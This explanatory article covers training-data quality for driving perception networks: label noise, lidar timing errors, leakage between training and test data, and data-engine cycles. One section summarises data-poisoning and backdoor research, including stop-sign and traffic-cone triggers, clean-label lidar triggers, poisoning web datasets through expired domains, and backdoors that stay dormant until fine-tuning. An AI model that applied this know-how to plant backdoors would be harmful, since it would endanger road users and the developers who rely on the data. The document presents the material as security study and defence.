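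For small objects, misplaced boxes reduce detection accuracy far more than missing or extra labels do. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports that missing or extra labels at a rate of 60% lowered mean AP by less than 2 points, while misplaced boxes at a rate of 30% nearly halved it. Geometry explains at least part of this difference. Shifting a 12-pixel square box sideways by 4 pixels reduces its overlap with the true box to 0.50. The same shift leaves a 120-pixel box with an overlap of 0.94.

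### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

All these experiments use random errors, the easier kind for a network to withstand. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the class labels are wrong at random. Then 60% of the pedestrians still have the right label, and each wrong class gets only about 4%. The network trains on many similar pedestrians, and the most common label among them is the right one.

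*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) added 20 noisy labels for every clean one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks still learned the digits, even when the errors were biased towards particular classes, as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any other. This depends on having plenty of data. *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN* (2021) notes that a large network should withstand several types of random noise if it has enough examples, but that it eventually starts to memorise the wrong labels, especially when there are many.

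A systematic error follows some feature of the image, so it can be rare in the dataset and still affect every example of one kind of object or scene. If annotators label every electric-scooter rider "pedestrian", they may mislabel only one object in 10,000, but every scooter rider will have the wrong label. The network then has no correct examples of scooter riders to learn from, and collecting more data under the same labeling instructions reinforces the error.

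In the formula above, a systematic omission sets m to 1 for the objects it affects, so the best score for them is zero. This is probably part of what happened to the detectors trained on KITTI, since the boxes missing from KITTI are mostly small or hard to see, and many lie in known regions. Someone who deliberately alters labels can concentrate the errors in the same way.

Methods for training on imperfect labels have the same weakness. Chadwick and Newman adapted co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. Networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so after some training a wrong label usually has a high loss. Each network is therefore trained only on the examples that had low losses in the other. On KITTI with several types of random label error at 50%, their version raised AP from 31.7 to 60.5, almost the score with clean labels.

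They then tried co-teaching on images that an existing detector had labelled automatically. Such a labeller tends to make the same mistake on similar images. Co-teaching raised AP only from 30.2 to 32.7 on a hand-labelled subset of the test images. The detector without co-teaching scored 52.8 on the full test set, which had automatic labels. Differences between the two sets of images may account for part of the gap, but a network also scores higher for reproducing labelling errors when the test data has the same errors as the training data.

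The problem is most severe when every label is wrong. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) studies drones that carry an ordinary camera and a thermal one. When the two images don't line up, a box drawn on one is in the wrong place on the other. The paper points out that existing methods for noisy labels assume there are many reliable labels, but here none are reliable.

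### How moving objects end up with misplaced boxes

Lidar produces a systematic error of this kind. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but most datasets give all the boxes in a scan a single timestamp. Suppose a car is moving at 30 metres per second and the laser reaches it 30 milliseconds after the timestamp. An annotator who fits a box neatly around the car's points will place the box 0.9 metres ahead of where the car was at the timestamp.

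In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated these errors in two public datasets and one owned by the truck manufacturer Traton. For each vehicle, they searched for a path with plausible speed, acceleration and turning. They used the path to shift every lidar point to where it would have been at the timestamp, then looked for the boxes that best fitted the shifted points. The corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of these points than the originals.

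Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected position. Most of the error lay along the direction of travel, and it grew with the vehicle's speed but was no smaller for nearby vehicles. This pattern fits the timing explanation well. The size of a typical error is less certain, because the team corrected only ten sequences from each dataset and, for Argoverse 2, chose the ten fastest.

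The direction of the error depends on how a dataset defines its timestamps. Argoverse 2 records every point after the timestamp, so its boxes tend to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the lidar scans the busiest part of the road before the timestamp, and the boxes tend to be too far back. Boxes that are too far forward make the gap to a car driving ahead look larger than it is, and boxes that are too far back make an oncoming car look further away than it is.

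To see whether such errors matter for benchmarks, Justo Miro and colleagues shifted the test boxes of Argoverse 2 by random amounts of similar size. The AP of the VoxelNeXt detector fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger change than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. They did not retrain the detector, so the experiment shows how much wrong test labels can change a score, not how much they harm training. The random shifts also don't reproduce the systematic part of the errors. A network trained on boxes that are always too far forward will probably learn to place them there, and its predictions would be scored as correct on a test set with the same fault.

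### Finding and correcting wrong labels automatically

Relabelling everything is expensive, so developers look for methods that flag suspicious labels for a person to check. These methods usually run a detector over the images and compare its output with the labels. A confident detection with no labelled box nearby may be an object that the annotators missed.

Before the big relabelling project, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested this approach on KITTI's pedestrians. They first built a reference set by carefully relabelling 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that the share rises to 49% if small, doubtful and "don't care" pedestrians count. The 18% figure covers pedestrians at least 25 pixels high. If the limit is raised to 40 pixels,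 their counts leave 129 errors, and the share falls to about 13% by the same formula.

Reviewing a detector's output would have revealed only some of the errors. Of 330 errors in one comparison, the detector YOLOX had produced a box for 186, so reviewers could not have found the other 44% this way. With no limit on size, up to 66% of errors would have stayed hidden. The pedestrians annotators overlook are often small or half hidden, and detectors tend to miss them too.

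The 2026 project allowed a larger test on real errors from all four datasets. On KITTI, reviewing every detection that matches no label would find nearly all the errors, but only one in 56 of the boxes reviewed would be an error. A useful method therefore has to rank the real errors near the top. The table shows each method at its best balance between precision (the share of flagged boxes that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that it flags).

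| Method, on KITTI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by the detector's confidence | 57% | 62% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% |

The simplest ranking did best on all four datasets, including KITTI. Loss inspection used a different detector from the other methods, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

One likely reason for the poor results is that researchers mostly develop these methods on artificial errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) introduced the loss method and a benchmark of four simulated error types. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a network to recognise errors that the researchers had inserted. The network found about 96% of the errors when the test errors were also artificial, but a randomly deleted box often belongs to an obvious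 object that human annotators would rarely miss.

Systematic errors are also harder to find. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), detection of random class errors on Pascal VOC improved steadily as the errors became more common. When the errors followed a fixed rule, with each class relabeled as the next one on a list, detection performance peaked at an error rate of 10% and then fell.

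Automatic correction has similar limits. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports a method that changes a class label when a detector's predictions agree across several altered versions of the image. After random errors had lowered the accuracy of KITTI class labels to 86.8%, the method raised it to 95.7%. This is a good result, but random errors are the type that careful human annotators make least often.

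A person still has to confirm most corrections, and doing this with too little effort can make a dataset worse. In the 2025 study, the quickest check asked 11 people one question, "Is the object a pedestrian?" It introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality checks of this kind added more errors than they removed. The most careful procedure asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. It collected an average of 48 answers per box and took 125 seconds of work, compared with 38 for the quickest check.

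More votes per object help because a borderline object can be accepted or rejected by chance. Suppose 45% of all annotators would call a blurred shape a pedestrian, so a majority vote should reject it. The chance that a majority accepts it anyway is 37% with 11 votes and about 20% with 48. Extra votes don't remove a bias that annotators share. In the 2026 project, annotators saw a suggested class with each box, which raised that class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects on COCO. A statistical correction reduced the bias to 7 points.

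### When test scenes resemble training scenes

Even with perfect labels, a dataset can give a misleading test score if the training and test data overlap, which is called leakage. This is easy to cause by accident with video. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, a test frame has a 96% chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The network can then score well by remembering the scene.

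Most driving datasets avoid this by keeping each recorded sequence in one set, but a car often drives down the same street more than once. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 85% of the test samples in nuScenes and 42% in Argoverse 2 were within 5 metres of a training sample.

In online mapping, a network draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data. If a street was in the training data, the network can reproduce the memorised map instead of relying on that sensor data. In one example, a network drew a side road that was not visible in any of the camera images.

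Lilja and colleagues split both datasets again so that training and test data came from different streets. They kept the mix of neighbourhoods similar and, for nuScenes, the weather and time of day. They also tried separating whole cities or districts. The table gives mean AP for MapTRv2, a leading mapping network, which they retrained for each split.

| Training and test data | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
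|---|---|---|
| Original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Different streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Different cities or districts (average) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Remembered streets explain only part of the fall on nuScenes. The dataset covers only about 5 square kilometres, so a network tested on new streets also encounters road layouts unlike any in its training data. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, tried to separate the two effects. They confirmed the fall with their own training runs, in which MapTRv2's score dropped from 61.0 to 25.0 and its median drawing error rose from 1.9 to 4.1 metres. They then compared test scenes near the training data with distant ones whose road layouts were equally familiar. Error was higher in the distant scenes, by 25% on nuScenes and 7% on Argoverse 2.

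This suggests that memorizing particular places explains only part of the drop, and that unfamiliar layouts explain much of the rest. Both matter to the developer, but they need different fixes. A better split of the data stops memorized places from inflating the test score. It doesn't fix the model's weakness on new layouts, which the original split hid and which comes from having too few layouts in the training data.

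Leakage can also lead developers to spend money on changes that help little on new streets. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original division of the data, but by at most 0.7 on new streets. An extra training task, estimating depth, had added 3.2 points in earlier tests on nuScenes but made no significant difference on new streets. The ranking of the competing networks stayed largely the same, so the old scores were still a fair guide to which network was better, though not to how well any of them worked.

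Near-duplicates within the training set can also be a problem. Hubbertz and colleagues grouped training samples with nearly identical road layouts and kept one from each group. On most data splits, moderate pruning raised the score slightly, while removing the same number of samples at random never did. They attribute this to repeated layouts making up too much of the average loss.

Online mapping is probably close to the worst case for geographic leakage, because roads rarely change between visits. Pedestrians and moving cars differ from one visit to the next, so memorizing a street helps a detector less, although parked cars and familiar backgrounds may still help. Even so, NVIDIA's researchers kept training and test streets separate in the scaling study described earlier.

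Whether a test should use new streets depends on where the system will work. If a driverless taxi will only serve streets in its training data, it could reasonably benefit from remembering them, and a test on those streets would be fair. Its developer would still need test scenes recorded after the training data, because roadworks may have moved some lanes since then, making the remembered map wrong in those places.

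## What can deliberate tampering with training data do?

Deliberate tampering with training data, which security researchers call data poisoning, can do more damage with fewer examples than careless annotation does, because the attacker chooses where the errors go. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's performance from poisoning that induces specific behaviour.

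Ordinary testing usually catches an attack that makes a network worse in general, because the test score falls. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe an earlier experiment in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. They expect that a developer would notice the poor performance on a validation set.

A backdoor is harder to catch. The network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, and then it makes the error the attacker wants. The developer's test images don't contain the trigger, so the score barely changes, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't help. The rule of three no longer applies, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears.

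A few poisoned images can have a large effect, even though ten unusual images in a million barely change the average loss. This is probably because poisoned images all share one pattern, the trigger, whereas images of a rare condition differ from each other in many ways. A network that learns to respond to the trigger fits all the poisoned images at once and will respond to the same trigger in new images. The ordinary training images don't correct this, because none of them contains the trigger.

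### Stop signs and lane markings

Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, plus copies with a small mark on the sign and a false label. They tried three different marks, and the resulting networks classed 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained on clean data. The team also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classed a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

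In the network with the lowest average, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs had fallen from 88% to 76%, but the averages obscured this drop. A developer who scored each class separately might have noticed it, but would have had no particular reason to suspect tampering.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a particular arrangement of two traffic cones as the trigger. They altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public dataset and trained four lane detectors on the altered dataset. With 20 altered images (0.6%), the detected direction of travel was wrong by 16 to 25 degrees on average when the cones were in view. Altering 100 images increased this only slightly, to between 21 and 25 degrees. A car heading 20 degrees off course is 3.4 metres to one side after 10 metres, which is nearly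 the width of a lane. On ordinary images, the average error was below 3 degrees with or without tampering.

Each of these averages comes from just 50 test images, but Han and colleagues also tried the attack on two real vehicles. One misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees.

Other researchers have found physical attacks less dependable. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that existing lane-detection backdoors had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed, though their own attack raised the success rate by 25 points on average. For object detectors, *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing attacks fail in some cases even with much more poisoned data. It also cites earlier work in which networks trained with artificial triggers responded less reliably to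 physical ones.

### Poisoned data with correct labels

A careful reviewer can find false labels, but tampering can also work when every label is correct. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a small cluster of lidar points to some of the cars in a detection network's training scenes. The cars were still labeled "car", so the network learned the cluster as another sign of a car. When the same cluster appeared on a pedestrian or cyclist, the network tended to classify that person as a car.

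Parsons and Li altered 0.5% of the training data for a PointPillars detector. The detector then misclassified 73% of the objects that carried the trigger but performed almost normally on ordinary scenes. Even careful relabelling would not reveal this attack, because no label is wrong. The researchers inserted the trigger points into existing recordings by computer, and it is unknown whether a real object would have the same effect.

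### Web data and pretrained weights

Developers who use public data rely on everyone who can change it. Many web datasets consist of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The content at an address can change after the dataset's creators have checked it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domain names in these addresses had expired and were for sale. For $60, a buyer could have gained control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, the CLIP training set mentioned earlier, or about 40,000 images.

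Far fewer images may be enough. The team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a CLIP model on it to make the model misclassify one particular image without any trigger. This worked 60% of the time. New datasets are also exposed. Gathering the list of images for COYO-700M, another large collection, took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired sites that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

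Many developers download a network that someone else has already trained, then train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 75% on ordinary signs and 62% on signs bearing the backdoor's trigger. A network that had never been backdoored scored 73% and 70%.

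*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that is inactive in the downloaded network and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the network on clean data. Testing the download therefore does not reveal the backdoor, and retraining every layer does not remove it. In one test on aerial photographs, the fine-tuned network was 89% accurate on ordinary images, but adding the trigger changed its answer to "parking lot" for 87% of the images that showed something else. Retraining every layer had given better protection before, and the paper cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to zero when the user did this.

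The attacker has to anticipate what the network will be used for and collect some similar data. Jin and colleagues tested classification of digits, aerial photographs and medical images, so results for driving could differ. Six of the seven defences they tried either did not reliably remove the backdoor without seriously harming the network or failed after further fine-tuning. The seventh worked only on CLIP models.

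### Hashes, provenance records and filters

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. If a dataset's creators publish the hash of each image, users can discard every download that doesn't match.

Checking each downloaded image against its original hash prevents the substitution of images after publication, but it also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because many sites resize or recompress images. Enforcing the check would therefore have left a third of the dataset. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

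A company that stores its own recordings avoids this problem, since nobody needs to resize the originals. It can hash each file as the car uploads it, and record which car made it, who labelled it and who has changed it since. If a supplier later turns out to be untrustworthy, the company can remove everything that supplier handled and retrain.

Hashes and records protect integrity only in the sense of showing whether the data have changed. If someone placed a trigger in the street before the car drove past, the recording would still be authentic and its hash would still match.

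Developers can also look for poisoned examples by filtering out images that are unusual for their class. But images of rare conditions are unusual too, so a strict filter may discard the only ten images of a child at night along with the poisoned ones. Keeping every unusual image would leave the poisoned ones in the data. Other methods examine the trained network. Han and colleagues tried a standard remedy, removing the units that were least active on ordinary images, and found that the backdoor survived until they had removed so many units that lane detection suffered. Several other well-known defences did not apply because they depend on identifying a suspicious class, and a lane detector has no classes.

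### Training separate networks and voting

All these defences depend on a guess about what the attacker will do. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that assumes only a limit on how many examples the attacker changes. The developer divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one network on each, and classifies each new image by a vote among the networks. The developer assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example affects one part and can change at most one vote.

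Suppose 25 networks classify a sign, and 18 vote "stop", five vote "speed limit" and two vote for other signs. If an attacker switches six votes from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 12 to 11, but a seventh switch makes it lose. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if the attacker adds or removes up to six training examples, whatever they contain. Altering an image counts as removing one example and adding another, which may fall in different parts of the training data, so the guarantee covers up to three altered images.

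The guarantee is that poisoning won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger can't fool networks trained on clean data, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly.

The drawback is that each network learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. When the data was split into 50 parts, each network had about 780 images. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

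| What the attacker can change | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 added or removed examples |
| Images and labels | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 added or removed examples |
| Labels only | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 changed labels |
| Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 changed labels |

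The guarantee was weaker with 100 networks than with 50, because the individual networks became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed. Even the better result covers only ten altered images, or 0.03% of the data. Parsons and Li altered 0.5%, which would be 196 images here. Because k networks can never withstand more than k/2 changes, covering 196 altered images would take at least 784 networks, each trained on about 50 images, or roughly one per class.

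The method works much better if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. All the networks can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each uses its own part of the data only for the labels. With 400 networks, the vote is nearly 96% accurate and withstands changes to 0.4% of the labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how each network would respond to changed labels, which gives much stronger guarantees against them with a small number of networks. But there may be little room for improvement in the general case. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is already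 within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the paper's conjecture is true and the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

Levine and Feizi's guarantee applies to classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, so a developer would first have to define when two networks' outputs count as the same vote. The car would also have to run every network on every frame.

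### How likely is an attack?

Shafiee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that careful model learning should prevent or limit training-set poisoning, and that attackers were more likely to feed deceptive sensor inputs to a finished network. That is reasonable for a company that records and labels its own data. Parsons and Li agree that such a company gives outsiders no natural opportunity to change labels. An outsider could still place objects where the recording cars will pass, but to appear in 0.5% of a dataset as large as NVIDIA's 8,192 hours, an object would have to be in view for about 41 hours of driving. A smaller share might be enough, as it was for CLIP, though nobody has shown this for lidar. An employee with access to the files could tamper with the data much more easily.

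A company that uses outside labellers is more exposed, and this is the threat Han and colleagues considered. The company can send a sample of the images to a second supplier and compare the labels, but if 20 of 3,626 images are bad, a random check of 100 has only about a 43% chance of including one. Strangers can tamper with public web data, but checking hashes or using an early trusted copy removes much of that risk.

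Pretrained weights are probably the hardest to check. Many defences need the original training data, and *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that users of someone else's network often cannot get it. In practice, users can protect themselves by choosing a trustworthy supplier and verifying that the downloaded file matches the supplier's release.

None of these works documents a poisoned perception network in service. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched two web datasets for images that had changed after the site hosting them got a new owner. The one match in the first dataset was a reseller showing advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in the second. The search covered only this method of attack. A backdoor in a car could also go unrecognised after causing a crash. Misreading a marked stop sign would look like an ordinary perception failure unless investigators tested the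 network with and without the mark.

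## How is a failure turned into new training data?

When a perception network fails, developers usually try to fix it by collecting similar cases, labeling them and retraining the network. The industry calls this cycle a data engine or data flywheel. In the version that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, engineers pick out wrong predictions and wrong labels from a system in use, send them to annotators, retrain the network on the corrected data, release it and repeat the process.

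*Physical AI* (2026), which covers machine learning for robots more broadly, divides one turn of the cycle into four operations: collect, curate, train and accept. Acceptance requires comparing the new network with the current one on held-out data collected under conditions absent from training.

Suppose a test car approaches a man in a wheelchair crossing the road at dusk. The detector returns no bounding box for him, and the safety driver brakes.

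### Noticing a miss without labels

The recording of this drive has no labels, so nobody can calculate an average precision from it. The simplest substitute is the driver's braking. According to *Physical AI*, flywheels have worked best where success is easy to detect, as with a robot that can sense whether it is holding an object. Braking is also easy to detect, but drivers only intervene when the car is about to do something wrong. If the man had been waiting on the pavement, the detector could have missed him without anyone noticing.

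Engineers can also look for disagreement between outputs that ought to match. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) does this with successive frames and with pairs of cameras. If tracking software is still following a car from earlier frames but the detector returns no box there, the detector may have missed it. With two cameras side by side, software moves each detection from one image to the matching place in the other and checks for a box there.

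Some of these mismatches are false alarms, because trackers drift and detectors sometimes report cars that do not exist. The team trained a classifier to separate real misses from false alarms, using simple features such as the size of the box and the number of detections overlapping it. On KITTI, flagging every mismatch between frames gave an average precision of 0.65 to 0.87, depending on the detector. The classifier raised this to between 0.87 and 0.94, although it was trained only on images from a video game.

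Those scores cover only cars, and only the candidates that the comparison produced. The comparison can produce a candidate only if the detector finds the object at least once. If the network has never learned what a wheelchair user looks like, it may miss that person in every frame from both cameras, leaving no disagreement to flag. The method is therefore poor at finding complete gaps in the training data, although it is good at finding intermittent detections.

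Another sensor can help with those. A lidar may return a person-sized cluster of points where the camera network predicted no bounding box, even if no network can identify the object. A larger network run later in a data centre can also check the camera network's output, but it will miss the same objects if it was trained on the same labels.

Engineers also collect frames in which the network is uncertain. For a score p, they often measure uncertainty as entropy, −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.95. This method would have missed the man in the wheelchair unless the car also stored the weak candidate boxes that a detector normally discards.

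Where labelled data exist, software can search for weak slices that nobody has named. It groups the network's errors by their features and looks for groups with a high error rate. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes sorting errors by concept, size, occlusion and type of failure, then clustering them and removing duplicates, so that people can review a few typical cases from each cluster.

A search over many slices will also find some that look weak only by chance. Suppose it examines 1,000 slices with 50 pedestrians each, and the true miss rate is 10% in all of them. About 25 slices will still show a miss rate of 20% or more. Engineers therefore need to check a suspicious slice on fresh images before they spend money on repairing it.

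### Working out the cause

When a network misses a wheelchair user, training it on more pictures of wheelchair users will help only if a lack of them caused the miss. An engineer can learn a good deal about the cause by searching the training labels and looking at the frames just before and after the failure.

| What the engineer finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain no wheelchair users | Missing condition | Collect and label some |
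| They contain many, but annotators left out the boxes | Wrong labels | Correct the labels and the instructions |
| They contain many with good labels, and the network misses those too | Network or training method | Change the network or train it differently |
| The detector finds the man at 20 metres but not at 60 | Too few pixels | A better camera, or a lower speed |

Moustafa and colleagues sort causes in a similar way. They separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and ambiguity in the images and remains however much data is added. They treat an unsuitable network design as a separate gap. The rows can overlap. For example, a small, dark figure is harder to detect and is probably also rare in the training data.

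The cause of a failure determines what happens to the failed example. In the *WeVisOne-VL* procedure, the developers leave an example with a reliable label unchanged, and may show it to the network more often or use it to search for related images. If the label is defective, they correct it first. Cases that reviewers cannot resolve stay out of training.

A fleet produces more failures than anyone can treat, so developers also have to choose among them. *DriveFoundry* (2026) defines the ideal priority of a new label as how much training on it would improve driving. Nobody can know this without doing the training, so in practice *DriveFoundry* ranks failures by their severity, the scenes they cover, how much different models disagree about them, and the cost of labeling them.

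### Searching ten million frames

The fleet may already have filmed other wheelchair users without anyone labelling them. A model such as CLIP can search for them because it converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length. The usual measure of how well a picture u matches a phrase v is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

An engineer types "person in a wheelchair crossing a road", and the computer ranks every stored frame by its similarity to the phrase. The engineer can also use the failed frame as the query, which helps when an object is hard to describe, but this search will also return frames that resemble it only because they show dusk or a junction. A distant figure has little influence on the numbers that represent a whole street scene, so it often makes sense to compare crops of possible objects instead.

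Rarity makes the results of even a good search mostly wrong. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one frame in 100,000, and a filter finds 90% of those frames while wrongly accepting 0.1% of the others. Ten million frames contain 100 true cases. The filter returns 90 of them, along with about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its results are right. In general, with a condition of frequency π, a detection rate r and a false-alarm rate f:

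share of results that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For half the results to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

The false results are manageable if people check them. At five seconds a frame, a reviewer needs 14 hours to check the 10,090 results, compared with about 13,900 hours for all ten million frames. But if an automatic labeller accepted every result as a wheelchair user, 99% of the new labels would be wrong, and the errors would be systematic, which is the kind that networks learn.

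A second filter can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false cases remain. This estimate assumes that the two filters' errors are unrelated, but both are likely to mistake a pushchair or a man on a bench for a wheelchair user. Labelling some of these lookalikes is also useful, because the network can learn from them to distinguish wheelchair users from similar objects and people.

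The 90 frames also contain less variety than their number suggests. At ten frames a second, 100 frames cover ten seconds, so if each wheelchair user stays in view for five seconds, the search has found two people. Frames recorded ten seconds apart could show nearly 100 different people, but recording ten million frames that way would take about 28,000 hours of driving instead of 278.

Cheaper searching lets developers search more, but it doesn't change these proportions. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) combines the judgements of several vision-language models run on a local computer, and claims to cut the marginal cost of finding rare scenes by 97% compared with cloud services.

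### Does selection beat choosing at random?

In active learning, a network helps choose which examples people label. For a very rare condition, random selection finds far fewer examples. A random sample of 10,000 frames would contain 0.1 wheelchair frames on average, while the search above found 90 with a similar number of checks.

The advantage is less certain for more common conditions. The frames that make a network most uncertain include blurred images, duplicates of one odd scene, and objects that annotators cannot identify either. In the label-noise experiments by Ryoo and colleagues, a detector that concentrated on its hardest examples did worse than an ordinary one when many labels were wrong. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual active-learning methods struggle with the long tail because their designers mainly wanted to reduce the cost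 of labelling.

A fair comparison between selecting data and sampling it randomly gives both methods the same number of examples and the same amount of training. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) reports substantially better detection of rare objects when training on 20% of the data, selected by a vision-language model, than with random sampling.

The most carefully controlled test of a whole cycle concerns planning rather than detection. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images directly into a driving path. They inserted a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle into reconstructions of real streets, and sorted the scenes into four levels of difficulty by the time left before a collision. After each round, they divided the new scenes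 among the levels in proportion to the model's failure rate on each. For example, if the model failed 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% of the time on the four levels, 400 new scenes would be split into 192, 128, 64 and 16.

This method was tested against three alternatives, all starting from the same network after one round and using the same number of training steps. The planned paths of a model called ReCogDrive avoided a collision 75.1% of the time when the failure rates were updated every round, 72.3% when they were frozen after the first round, and about 69% with equal shares or random sampling.

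Selection helped by only six points. The test's 200 scenarios are based on just 20 recorded scenes. Even if the scenarios were independent, the standard error at this level would be about three points, so the evidence that updating the map adds to the benefit of having one is weak.

### AIDE and the Mcity Data Engine

*AIDE* (2024), by Mingfu Liang and colleagues, automates most of the cycle for object detection. A vision-language model describes each image. If the description names something outside the detector's list of classes, such as a wheelchair, AIDE treats it as a possible gap, retrieves similar images and uses an open-vocabulary detector to draw bounding boxes. It then retrains the car's detector on these machine-made labels. A large language model proposes varied test scenes, and people verify the retrained detector's predictions on them.

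Liang and colleagues claim similar performance with less labelling and less training. People work mainly on the final check, where they correct wrong boxes, and the team tested retraining with corrections from 10, 20 and 30 images. Bogdoll and colleagues say that the automatic steps have weaknesses, because the written descriptions can be too limited to reveal every new class and single open-vocabulary detectors do not draw high-quality boxes. People therefore still have to review every prediction of a new class.

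If training samples all images equally, the network rarely sees the few that humans labelled. With 30 human-labelled images and 3,000 machine-labelled ones, about half of all batches of 64 would contain no human-labelled image. Developers can sample the human-labelled images more often, but the network may then memorise them. If a quarter of every batch comes from those 30 images, the network trains on each of them 33 times as often as on a machine-labelled image.

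Rebalancing also changes what the network's scores mean. Suppose that among seated figures that look alike to the network, a share p are wheelchair users, and the developer shows those k times as often. The score that minimises the cross-entropy is then:

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.53. The network will find more wheelchair users, but it will also misclassify many people on benches as wheelchair users.

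Bogdoll and colleagues' own system is a more open successor. It covers every stage from collecting the data to releasing the network, and anyone can use the code. They tested it on fisheye cameras above road junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to find more pedestrians and cyclists.

They first measured how well twelve versions of open-vocabulary detectors could find people in such images. The model with the highest recall found 44% of the people, with a precision of 18%. The most precise model had a precision of 68% but found fewer than 2% of the people. The team then combined five models and kept a detection only if at least three agreed on it.

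Voting removes many false alarms, but it also discards people whom only one or two models found. The five models have recalls of 25% to 44%. If their misses were independent, three or more models would agree on only about 19% of the people. Models tend to find the same easy cases, so the real figure may well be higher, and the vote favours people who are easy to see.

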